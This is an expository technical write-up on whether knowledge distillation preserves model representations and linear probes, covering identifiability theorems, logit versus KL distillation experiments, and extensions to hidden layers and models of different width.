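1. **Write the teacher's probe in terms of its logits.** Each w_c is a weighted sum of unembeddings, with weights from H. The score w_c·f(x) is therefore the same weighted sum of the teacher's logits.
2. **Build a probe for the student.** Use the same weights and biases, but put the student's unembeddings in place of the teacher's. The new scores are weighted sums of the student's logits.
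3. **Compare the scores.** The two vectors of scores differ by Hᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)), whose length is at most ‖H‖ times the distance between the logits.
4. **Turn this into a KL divergence.** By the first inequality in step five, this is at most half the squared distance between the scores. Averaging over inputs gives the bound, and the best probe on the student can only do better than this one.

The sharper constant from step 5 reduces the ½ to ¼. The proof also shows how to move a probe without any pictures, because step 2 needs only H and the student's unembeddings.

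For example, suppose the score for "indoors" is the second coordinate of the embedding, which is the logit of "dog" in the three-label classifier. Since the logits sum to zero, the smallest weights that give this score are −⅓, ⅔ and −⅓ on cat, dog and ship. Splitting the score equally between "indoors" and "outdoors", with opposite signs, gives ‖H‖² = ⅓.

The squared logit distance for photograph a was 0.56, so by the theorem the KL divergence is at most 0.094. The first network's probe gives "indoors" a probability of 0.73, and the translated probe on the second network gives 0.62. The actual KL divergence is 0.026.

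### What a large factor means

The factor ‖H‖² is large if the probe needs large weights on the logits. This can happen because the concept's probability changes sharply from one input to another, or because the probe reads a direction in which the unembeddings hardly extend. If they extend 100 times less in that direction than in another, a probe weight vector of the same length needs logit weights up to 100 times as large, and the factor can grow 10,000-fold. The score is then a small difference between large quantities, so a slight mismatch in the logits can change it a lot.

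Stretching the teacher's embeddings and adjusting its unembeddings and probe to match does not change H. A large factor therefore reflects how the concept relates to the labels, and suggests that the concept has little effect on their relative scores. The student might still preserve such a concept, but the theorem would not guarantee it. If the teacher is a ten-class classifier of width 512, a suitable H may not exist, because the probe may read a direction that affects no label.

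### Three training losses

Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained with three losses. For photograph a, with the engineer's second network as the student, the losses and their derivatives with respect to the student's logits are:

| Loss for one input | Value | Derivative, cat | Derivative, dog | Derivative, ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.019 | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.005 |
| Sum of squared logit differences | 0.56 | −0.12 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
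| Sum of absolute logit differences | 1.12 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Under the KL loss, the derivative for "ship" is about a sixteenth the size of the derivative for "dog". Under the squared loss, "ship" has the largest derivative of the three labels, because its logit is furthest from the teacher's.

The average squared loss equals the squared logit distance, d_logit². Nielsen and colleagues included the absolute loss because it makes training more stable, and they prove that reducing it also limits the logit distance. If both models have a probability floor τ, then d_logit² is at most 2|log τ| times the average absolute loss. At τ = 10⁻⁷ this factor is 32, whereas the best factor for KL in step five, 2/τ, is 20 million.

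Logit matching predates this theory. Nielsen and colleagues cite Ba and Caruana's 2014 work and a 2021 comparison of KL divergence and squared error by Kim and colleagues. The theory adds a reason to expect that logit matching also preserves the representation.

### The experiments

They trained five teachers on each of three datasets. For each teacher, they trained five students with each loss, and the students learned only from that teacher's outputs.

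- **Synth** consists of points in a plane from seven classes, each spread over four spiral arms. The embeddings have two dimensions.
- **CIFAR-100** has photographs from 100 classes. The teachers were ResNet-50 networks and the students were smaller ResNet-18 networks, all with 50-dimensional embeddings.
- **SUB** has 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 species. In each picture one attribute, such as the colour of the breast, differs from what is normal for the species, and there are 33 such attributes. A fixed image model, DINOv2, turned each picture into 768 numbers, and a shallow network mapped these to a ten-dimensional embedding.

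On test data, the teachers' average label accuracy was 0.999 on Synth, 0.54 on CIFAR-100 and 0.92 on SUB. The students' results were:

| Data | Loss | Label accuracy | KL from teacher | Logit distance | mCCA | d_rep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77 | 0.58 | 49.5 or 6.07 |
| Synth | Absolute | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 | 1.44 or 0.17 |
| Synth | Squared | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
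| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute | 0.49 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared | 0.49 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| SUB | Absolute | 0.92 | 0.15 | 34 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| SUB | Squared | 0.92 | 0.17 | 32 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The students have nearly the same label accuracy, but their embeddings differ greatly. Nielsen and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a teacher and two of its students on Synth. The clusters next to class 1 were classes 2 and 6 in the teacher and in the student trained with the absolute loss, but not in the KL student.

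The largest difference was in how accurately linear classifiers could identify the altered attribute from the SUB embeddings. Their accuracy was 0.92 for the teachers, 0.75 for the students trained with the absolute loss, 0.72 for those trained with the squared loss, and 0.06 for the KL students, where random guessing would score 0.03. The KL students still had the highest accuracy on species.

Matching all the logits can also lower a narrow student's label accuracy. In a further test on SUB with one teacher, Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of the students' embeddings from two to ten dimensions. KL students reached the teacher's label accuracy with three dimensions, while logit-trained students needed at least six. However, the KL students' attribute accuracy stayed low at every width.

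### Problems with the d_rep figures

The d_rep values for Synth are uncertain. For KL students, the paper's main table gives 49.5, a fuller table in the appendix gives 6.07, and a figure caption gives about 6.9 for one student. The main table may contain squared values, since 6.9² is about 48. But squaring can't explain why students trained with the absolute loss have 1.44 in one table and 0.17 in the other, or why those trained with the squared loss have 0.20 in both.

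The bounds from step four provide a rough check, because they keep the ratio of d_rep to the logit distance within a fixed range for a fixed teacher. The ratio is between 0.06 and 0.08 for all three kinds of student in the appendix, but 0.64, 0.51 and 0.06 in the main table. The appendix values are more consistent with each other when read as plain values of d_rep, though this is not conclusive.

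For CIFAR-100 and SUB the two tables agree, but both could contain squared values. If they do, the ratio between the KL students' values and the squared-loss students' values on SUB falls from about 2,000 to about 44, which is still large.

On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of logit-trained student have almost the same logit distance and mCCA, but their d_rep differs sevenfold. Nielsen and colleagues suggest this may be because the absolute loss produces unembeddings with smaller singular values. But d_rep inverts only the first model's matrices, so this explanation works only if the student is the first model. In that case, as step two showed, d_rep values for different students are not comparable, although their mCCA values are.

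### How strong is the evidence?

In the Synth results, the KL divergence was fairly small, at 0.046, yet the mCCA was only 0.58. This adds to the theory in step three by showing that ordinary training can produce this combination in a two-dimensional network, without anyone constructing it by hand.

The comparison between losses is harder to interpret, because the students ended at different KL divergences from the teacher. The KL students' final divergence was about 27 times that of the squared-loss students on Synth, and about four times on SUB. This favours the logit losses in practice, since students trained with them matched the teacher better even in KL. But the KL students' embeddings may differ more from the teacher's partly because these students fitted its predictions less well.

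CIFAR-100 provides the fairest comparison because all three kinds of student had a KL divergence of about 1.3. The logit-trained students still had a much higher mCCA. However, 1.3 is a large divergence, so this result is weak evidence about students that match their teachers closely. A better test would be to save copies of each student during training and compare the copies whose KL divergences are small and equal.

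The SUB result also depends on the teachers' training. Nielsen and colleagues trained them to predict both the species and the altered attribute from the same ten numbers, so the embedding encoded the attributes by design. Since the attribute does not determine the species, it probably affects the teacher's label predictions mainly through the scores of unlikely species. KL distillation puts little pressure on the student to match those scores. A teacher trained only on species might encode fewer attributes, so the experiment does not show how much an ordinary probe would lose.

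Theorem 4.3 also doesn't explain the 0.72 and 0.75 by itself. The squared-loss students had a squared logit distance of about 1,000. A probe that gives all 33 attributes equal probability has a KL divergence of at most log 33 ≈ 3.5, so the theorem guarantees a lower divergence than that only if ‖H‖² is below about 0.007. The concept's scores would then have to be less than a tenth the size of the label logits.

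### Matching hidden states instead

An engineer with full access to the teacher could also train the student to copy its internal activations. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes methods that match the activations themselves from relational methods, which match how examples lie relative to one another.

A loss that compares the student's activations directly with the teacher's penalises harmless changes. Han (2026) demonstrates this in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* by rotating the activations in one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Later layers could largely undo such a rotation, but the squared difference from the original activations rose to about 700,000 per input. CKA, the score from step two that rotation doesn't change, stayed at 1.

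Han therefore proposes that a student should learn the teacher's equivalence class, meaning all the versions of its representation that differ by a rotation and a change of scale. This class is narrower than the identifiability class, which allows any invertible linear map. To compare losses, Han replaced all the layers of the model with random ones, kept its token vectors, and retrained it to match the original:

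| Loss | CKA with teacher | Perplexity relative to teacher | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0% |
| KL only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better. The student trained only on CKA had almost exactly the right geometry, but its predictions were useless. CKA ignores rotations, so training on it didn't force the student's embeddings to line up with the unembeddings used to compute its predictions.

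The KL student's CKA of 0.894 does not show that it lost linear structure. That value is averaged over layers, and stretching a representation can lower CKA by itself, as in step two. The student also kept the teacher's unembeddings, so at the last layer equal logits would have meant equal embeddings. Han calls the output loss "logit" distillation, but it is the KL divergence between softmax outputs, so these results do not test the logit losses of Nielsen and colleagues.

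Most of Han's students were damaged copies of their teachers, but one experiment distilled a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters into a separately pretrained one with 0.5 billion. Matching hidden states through a fitted linear map, with no loss on the outputs, raised the student's perplexity from 21 to more than a million. Training with KL alone lowered perplexity slightly, and adding the hidden-state loss to KL made it slightly worse.

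*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a method that trains a small network on the teacher's hidden states to answer the task's questions, then trains the student on that network's answers. On average, these students were 2.2 percentage points more accurate than students trained on the teacher's outputs, and 5.0 points more accurate than students trained to copy the teacher's hidden states.

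The engineer could borrow this idea by training the student to reproduce the output of the "indoors" probe along with the labels. This would protect that concept directly, whatever its factor ‖H‖², but not concepts the engineer didn't think to include.

### Do probes survive distillation in language models?

Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, and the available evidence on them looks more favourable to KL than the SUB result. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used a KL loss to distil Pythia-410M into students with widths from 128 to 1,024. They then trained new linear probes on the middle layer of the teacher and of three students, for six concepts such as whether a text is in French or about sports.

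Even at width 128, the probes' accuracy differed from the teacher's by 1.3 percentage points on average. It fell from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports and rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for computer code. The student's predictions matched the teacher's much less closely, with a KL divergence of 1.32 per token after halving the logits.

A student can't ignore these concepts as easily as the bird attributes. Whether a text is in French, for example, strongly affects which words are likely to come next, so ignoring it would greatly increase the KL. The probes' input is also an average over all the words in a text, and the words alone may be enough to identify it as French or about sports. A probe on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy came from the words. Sarkar and Deka trained no students on a logit loss, so their results do not show whether that loss would preserve finer concepts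 better.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) takes probes that detect harmful requests in four base models and applies them, without retraining, to distilled versions of those models. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by fine-tuning each base model on 800,000 samples from the larger model R1, so this kind of distillation uses the teacher's text, not its probabilities. The study compares each student with the base model it came from, not with the teacher, so it shows whether distillation disturbs what a student already represents.

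The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 30 to 35 degrees. Yet on the main test set, the probability that a probe scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by at most 0.011. On a second set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.042.

The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. On the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. An operator who reuses a probe after distillation should reset its threshold using labelled prompts.

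## Going further: hidden layers and models of different width

The guarantees so far apply to the last layers of two models that have equal width and meet the diversity condition. Many comparisons fall outside these limits. The engineer's ten-class classifier of width 512 doesn't meet the diversity condition, language models often differ in width, and people also probe middle layers.

### Coordinates that do not affect the output

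Marconato and colleagues extended the linear identifiability theorem to softmax models of any width, diverse or not. Their version separates the part of a representation the model distribution fixes from the part it leaves free.

The embeddings span a space S_f, and the shifted unembeddings span a space S_g. Projecting S_g onto S_f gives a subspace V_f, and projecting S_f onto S_g gives V_g. The log-ratios between labels depend only on each embedding's component in V_f and each shifted unembedding's component in V_g. V_f and V_g always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity.

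V_f can differ from the overlap of S_f and S_g. If all embeddings lie along (1, 0) and all shifted unembeddings lie along (1, 1), the two lines meet only at the origin. But because the dot products are not zero, V_f is the whole line of embeddings, V_g is the whole line of shifted unembeddings, and the effective complexity is 1.

Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity, an invertible linear map connects the V_f parts of their embeddings, and a second map connects the V_g parts of their shifted unembeddings. Together, the two maps must leave the dot products unchanged. By the theorem, two models have the same distribution exactly when they are extended-linearly equivalent. The parts outside V_f and V_g can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

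For example, we can give the three-label classifier an idle third coordinate, as in step one. Networks A and B both have the unembeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Network C is the two-dimensional "wide" network from step two.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C | Logits in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (4, 0.5) | 2, 1, −3 |
| b | (1, −2, 0) | (1, −2, 1) | (2, −1) | 1, −2, 1 |
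| c | (−2, −1, 1) | (−2, −1, 0) | (−4, −0.5) | −2, −1, 3 |
| d | (−1, 2, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (−2, 1) | −1, 2, −1 |

In A and B, the embeddings span all three dimensions but the shifted unembeddings span only the plane of the first two coordinates. V_f and V_g are both that plane, so the effective complexity is 2, as it is in C. The map from C to the V_f part of A halves the first coordinate, doubles the second and adds a zero, so (4, 0.5) becomes (2, 1, 0).

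Suppose photographs a and c show indoor scenes and b and d don't. In network A, a probe that classifies a photograph as indoors when the third coordinate is above 0.5 is always right. No linear probe can do this in network B, where the midpoint between a and c is (0, 0, 0.5), the same as the midpoint between b and d. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the score can't be above the threshold for both a and c and below it for both b and d. The same argument rules out a linear probe in network C, where both midpoints are the origin.

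The three networks make identical predictions, but only one encodes "indoors" linearly. A probe that reads only the first two coordinates of A would work in all three after a linear change to its weights. In the engineer's ten-class classifier, the effective complexity is at most nine, and a probe has the same guarantee only if it reads nothing outside those dimensions.

The effective complexity equals the rank of the matrix of centred logits from step one, so the engineer can compute it from a network's outputs without looking at the embeddings.

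### Properties that all equivalent models share

Marconato and colleagues used their theorem to ask which linear patterns in language models follow from the distribution alone. In one well-known pattern, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest".

They prove that two such differences between unembeddings are parallel within V_g exactly when the corresponding log-ratios are proportional. For example, the log-ratio of "easy" to "easiest" must be the same multiple of the log-ratio of "lucky" to "luckiest" after every possible text. This condition depends only on the distribution, so it holds in all equivalent models or in none. Outside V_g the differences can point anywhere, so the full vectors may be parallel in one model but not in another.

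The result about probes concerns questions added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents a question linearly if a fixed matrix and offset map the embedding of any text to the embedding of that text followed by the question, at least in the directions that decide the answer. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then reproduce the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if asked the question.

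This property also holds in all equivalent models or in none, provided that the directions that determine the answer lie in V_g and the directions in the text's embedding that the matrix uses lie in V_f. A diverse model always meets both conditions because its V_f and V_g are the whole space.

Trained language models look more regular than the theorem requires. When researchers plot the vectors along the directions in which they vary most, they often find parallel differences. If the free parts of the vectors were large, they would dominate these plots and hide the pattern, so Marconato and colleagues infer that the free parts are probably small. Perhaps the usual widths happen to make models diverse, or perhaps training favours representations with little in the free directions. Their theorem doesn't show which explanation is right, because it applies to all models with a given distribution,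 regardless of how they were produced.

### Models of different width

The extended theorem allows different widths, but it rarely applies to two trained models whose widths differ. A diverse model's effective complexity equals its width, and models with equal distributions have equal effective complexity. Two diverse models of different widths therefore can't have exactly the same distribution. To compare a language model of width 768 with one of width 1,024, we need a result about distributions that are close but not equal.

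Nielsen and colleagues give what they call an initial result of this kind in their 2026 paper. It extends the inequality from the proof in step four to models of different widths:

(1 − c₁²)μ₁ + … + (1 − c_m²)μ_m ≤ d_logit².

Here m is the width of the first model, and the canonical correlations c_i and the eigenvalues μ_i are now computed without subtracting the means. If the second model has a smaller width m′, every c_i with i > m′ counts as zero. Each model must use all of its dimensions.

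Suppose the first model has three dimensions, with eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, and the second has two. The missing direction contributes 1 to the left-hand side, so the squared logit distance can't be less than 1. If that distance is 2, the other two directions can contribute at most 1 in total, and both canonical correlations must be at least 0.89.

A narrow student can therefore match a wide teacher's logits only up to a limit. If the teacher has width 768 and its i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the squared distance between its logits and those of a width-384 student is at least 9.6% of the teacher's average squared logit length. When the narrower model comes first, the inequality covers all of that model's directions but does not restrict the wider model's extra directions.

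Both results assume that the models have the same labels, so neither applies to language models with different vocabularies. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their theorem holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

### Why the proof fails for hidden layers

The proof in step one relies on every log-ratio being a linear function of the embedding. An earlier hidden layer has no such relation to the output, because the layers after it can undo a nonlinear change.

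Suppose a hidden layer has two coordinates and represents three photographs as (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Another network adds the square of the first coordinate to the second, which gives (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If its next layers subtract that square, the two networks have the same output for every input. But a linear probe can separate the second photograph from the other two only in the first network, because in the other network its vector lies on a straight line between theirs.

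A real network's later layers may not be able to undo every such change exactly, but they can undo many, and neither equal predictions nor diversity at the last layer rules those changes out.

### The same function with different hidden layers

Hidden representations can differ widely even in linear networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer networks that map an input x to the hidden vector W₁x and then to the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged.

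The hidden layer often has more freedom than this. It can carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it before the output. In one task, each input was a random vector that stood for an item in a hierarchy, and the network had to output the item's place in that hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found weights that achieved the lowest possible error and arranged the items' hidden vectors into a picture of an elephant.

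The freedom almost disappears if we consider only the lowest-error solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights. The hidden vectors of any two such networks differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the dot products between hidden vectors within each network depend only on the training data. In the hierarchy task, these dot products reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the random inputs.

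To multiply the first of two input coordinates by 4 and leave the second unchanged, a balanced network can multiply the first by 2 in each layer, with W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1). An unbalanced network can have W₁ = diag(1, 1) and W₂ = diag(4, 1). The squared weights add up to 10 in the balanced network, which is the minimum, and to 19 in the unbalanced one. In every network that reaches the minimum, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden vectors of lengths 2 and 1. If the network doesn't have to reach the minimum, the hidden vectors can be any two that don't lie on one line through the origin.

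Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights favours representations that reflect the task. If we add small random errors to all the weights of the example networks, the expected squared error in the output is nearly twice as large in the unbalanced network as in the other. Low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not favour such representations. In the example, both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same in the two networks. In simulations, the same principles held for nonlinear networks.

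Two networks that compute the same function therefore need not have similar hidden layers. If their hidden layers do agree, some further pressure has probably shaped them, such as a need to tolerate noisy weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours solutions with the smallest weights. These solutions also discard input directions that are irrelevant to the task, which might help explain why language models seem to have little in their free directions. This explanation is tentative because the exact results concern linear networks.

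### When the later layers preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues obtain a guarantee for nonlinear networks by restricting how much the later layers can distort distances. A function is (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if it stretches or shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of at most 1 + L. With L = 0.1, points one unit apart end up between 0.91 and 1.1 units apart. The theorem requires this only for nearby points.

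It also requires that every network with the lowest possible loss has the same outputs, that the later layers are smooth and give different outputs for different hidden vectors, and that the hidden vectors fill a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. The hidden vectors of any two of these networks then agree up to a rigid motion, which is a combination of rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

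ε = c_D · √(2L + L²) · Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between two hidden vectors, and c_D is a constant that depends on the number of hidden dimensions D. The bound holds for essentially every input, not just on average. The proof has four steps:

1. **Connect the hidden layers.** Run the first network's later layers forwards and the second network's later layers backwards. Since the outputs are equal, this turns each hidden vector of the first network into the second network's hidden vector for the same input.
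2. **Limit the distortion.** Each half of this trip changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole trip changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)².
3. **Take the perfect case.** If L is 0, the connecting map preserves all distances, and such a map is a rigid motion.
4. **Allow a small distortion.** By a theorem from geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly.

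The bound guarantees little unless the later layers barely change distances. Nelson and colleagues report that c_D is about 18.8 in three dimensions. For the error to be smaller than Δ, which is already a very weak guarantee, L must be below 0.0014, meaning that the later layers can change distances by no more than 0.14%. The theorem is more useful for its prediction that networks whose later layers distort distances less should have more similar hidden layers.

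Nelson and colleagues tested this prediction on autoencoders for the MNIST handwritten digits. The decoders had three layers with orthogonal weight matrices, so most of the distortion came from the activation function, LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. The limit on 1 + L for the decoder is 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different random seeds, found the rigid motion that best aligned each pair's hidden vectors, and measured the remaining error. The error was smaller when the decoders distorted distances less.

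This supports the predicted trend but does not test the bound, because even α = 0.99 allows a distortion of 3%, more than 20 times the limit for three dimensions. Raising α also makes the whole network closer to linear, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of distortion from that of nonlinearity.

The condition is hard to check in a large model because it has to hold at every hidden vector the data can produce, and a sample of inputs may miss the worst vector. Nelson and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They argue that several common training techniques keep distortion low, and cite the alignment of trained models as indirect evidence.

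For some networks we can tell without measuring that the theorem doesn't apply. The logits of a ten-class classifier vary in at most nine dimensions. A hidden layer whose vectors fill a 512-dimensional region must therefore contain different vectors with the same logits, so no value of L is large enough. Autoencoders are better suited to the theorem because their output is a whole image.

Language models raise two further problems. First, texts are discrete, so their hidden vectors are separate points and do not fill a convex region. Second, training fixes the last-layer embedding only up to an invertible linear map, but Nelson and colleagues treat it as the output that training fixes. In the wide and tall networks from step two, for example, one network's embeddings are a stretched version of the other's. If we take their last layer as the hidden layer, there are no later layers to add distortion,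 so L is 0 and the theorem would wrongly imply that the embeddings agree up to a rigid motion. Using the centred logits as the output would repair the argument, but the condition would then have to cover the unembeddings too.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of true factors

All of these results concern agreement between models, or statistical identifiability. Recovering the hidden factors that generated the data, or structural identifiability, is harder.

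Training runs can agree with each other without recovering the true factors. For example, if y is the square of x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone who fits a straight line to unlimited data by least squares gets y = x − 1/6, even though the true relation is a curve. But if every run matches the true factors up to a rigid motion and an error of at most ε, then any two runs match each other up to a rigid motion and an error of at most 2ε.

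To get from agreement between models to recovery of the factors, Nelson and colleagues need assumptions about the data as well as the network. The process that turns the factors into data must itself nearly preserve distances. Sliding a white square across a black image is a good example, because moving a square four pixels wide one pixel to the right changes eight pixels wherever it starts. Changing the square's size is a worse example, because adding a border one pixel wide changes 20 pixels for a square of width 4 and 84 for a square of width 20.

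If the autoencoder also reconstructs its inputs perfectly, its hidden vectors match the true factors up to a rigid motion and a small error. If the factors are also statistically independent and not normally distributed, independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity by finding the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. Only the order and signs of the coordinates remain undetermined.

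Adding ICA to an ordinary autoencoder made each coordinate track a single factor more exclusively. On four sets of images with known factors, the average score for this rose from 0.39 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. ICA can also help align two models' representations when the factors are unknown. For the trained pairs in the earlier alignment test, applying ICA to each model separately achieved between 25% and 59% of the improvement from fitting a rotation between them, with the lowest figure for Pythia.

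Real data will rarely meet such assumptions exactly, so Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. They show that if the process that generates the data nearly preserves local distances, one can recover the factors up to a linear map and small errors. They then consider data of the form As + h(s), where s contains independent factors, A is an invertible matrix and h is a small nonlinear disturbance. ICA assumes that h is zero, but they prove that one can still recover A and s approximately when it is not.

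They measure closeness as an average over the data, while the theorem of Nelson and colleagues limits the distortion at every point. Closeness on average is easier to satisfy, since a few badly distorted inputs may not matter, but the guarantee also holds only on average. Someone who wants to interpret a single coordinate as the size of an object needs recovery, and therefore a reason to believe that the data come from a process of this kind.
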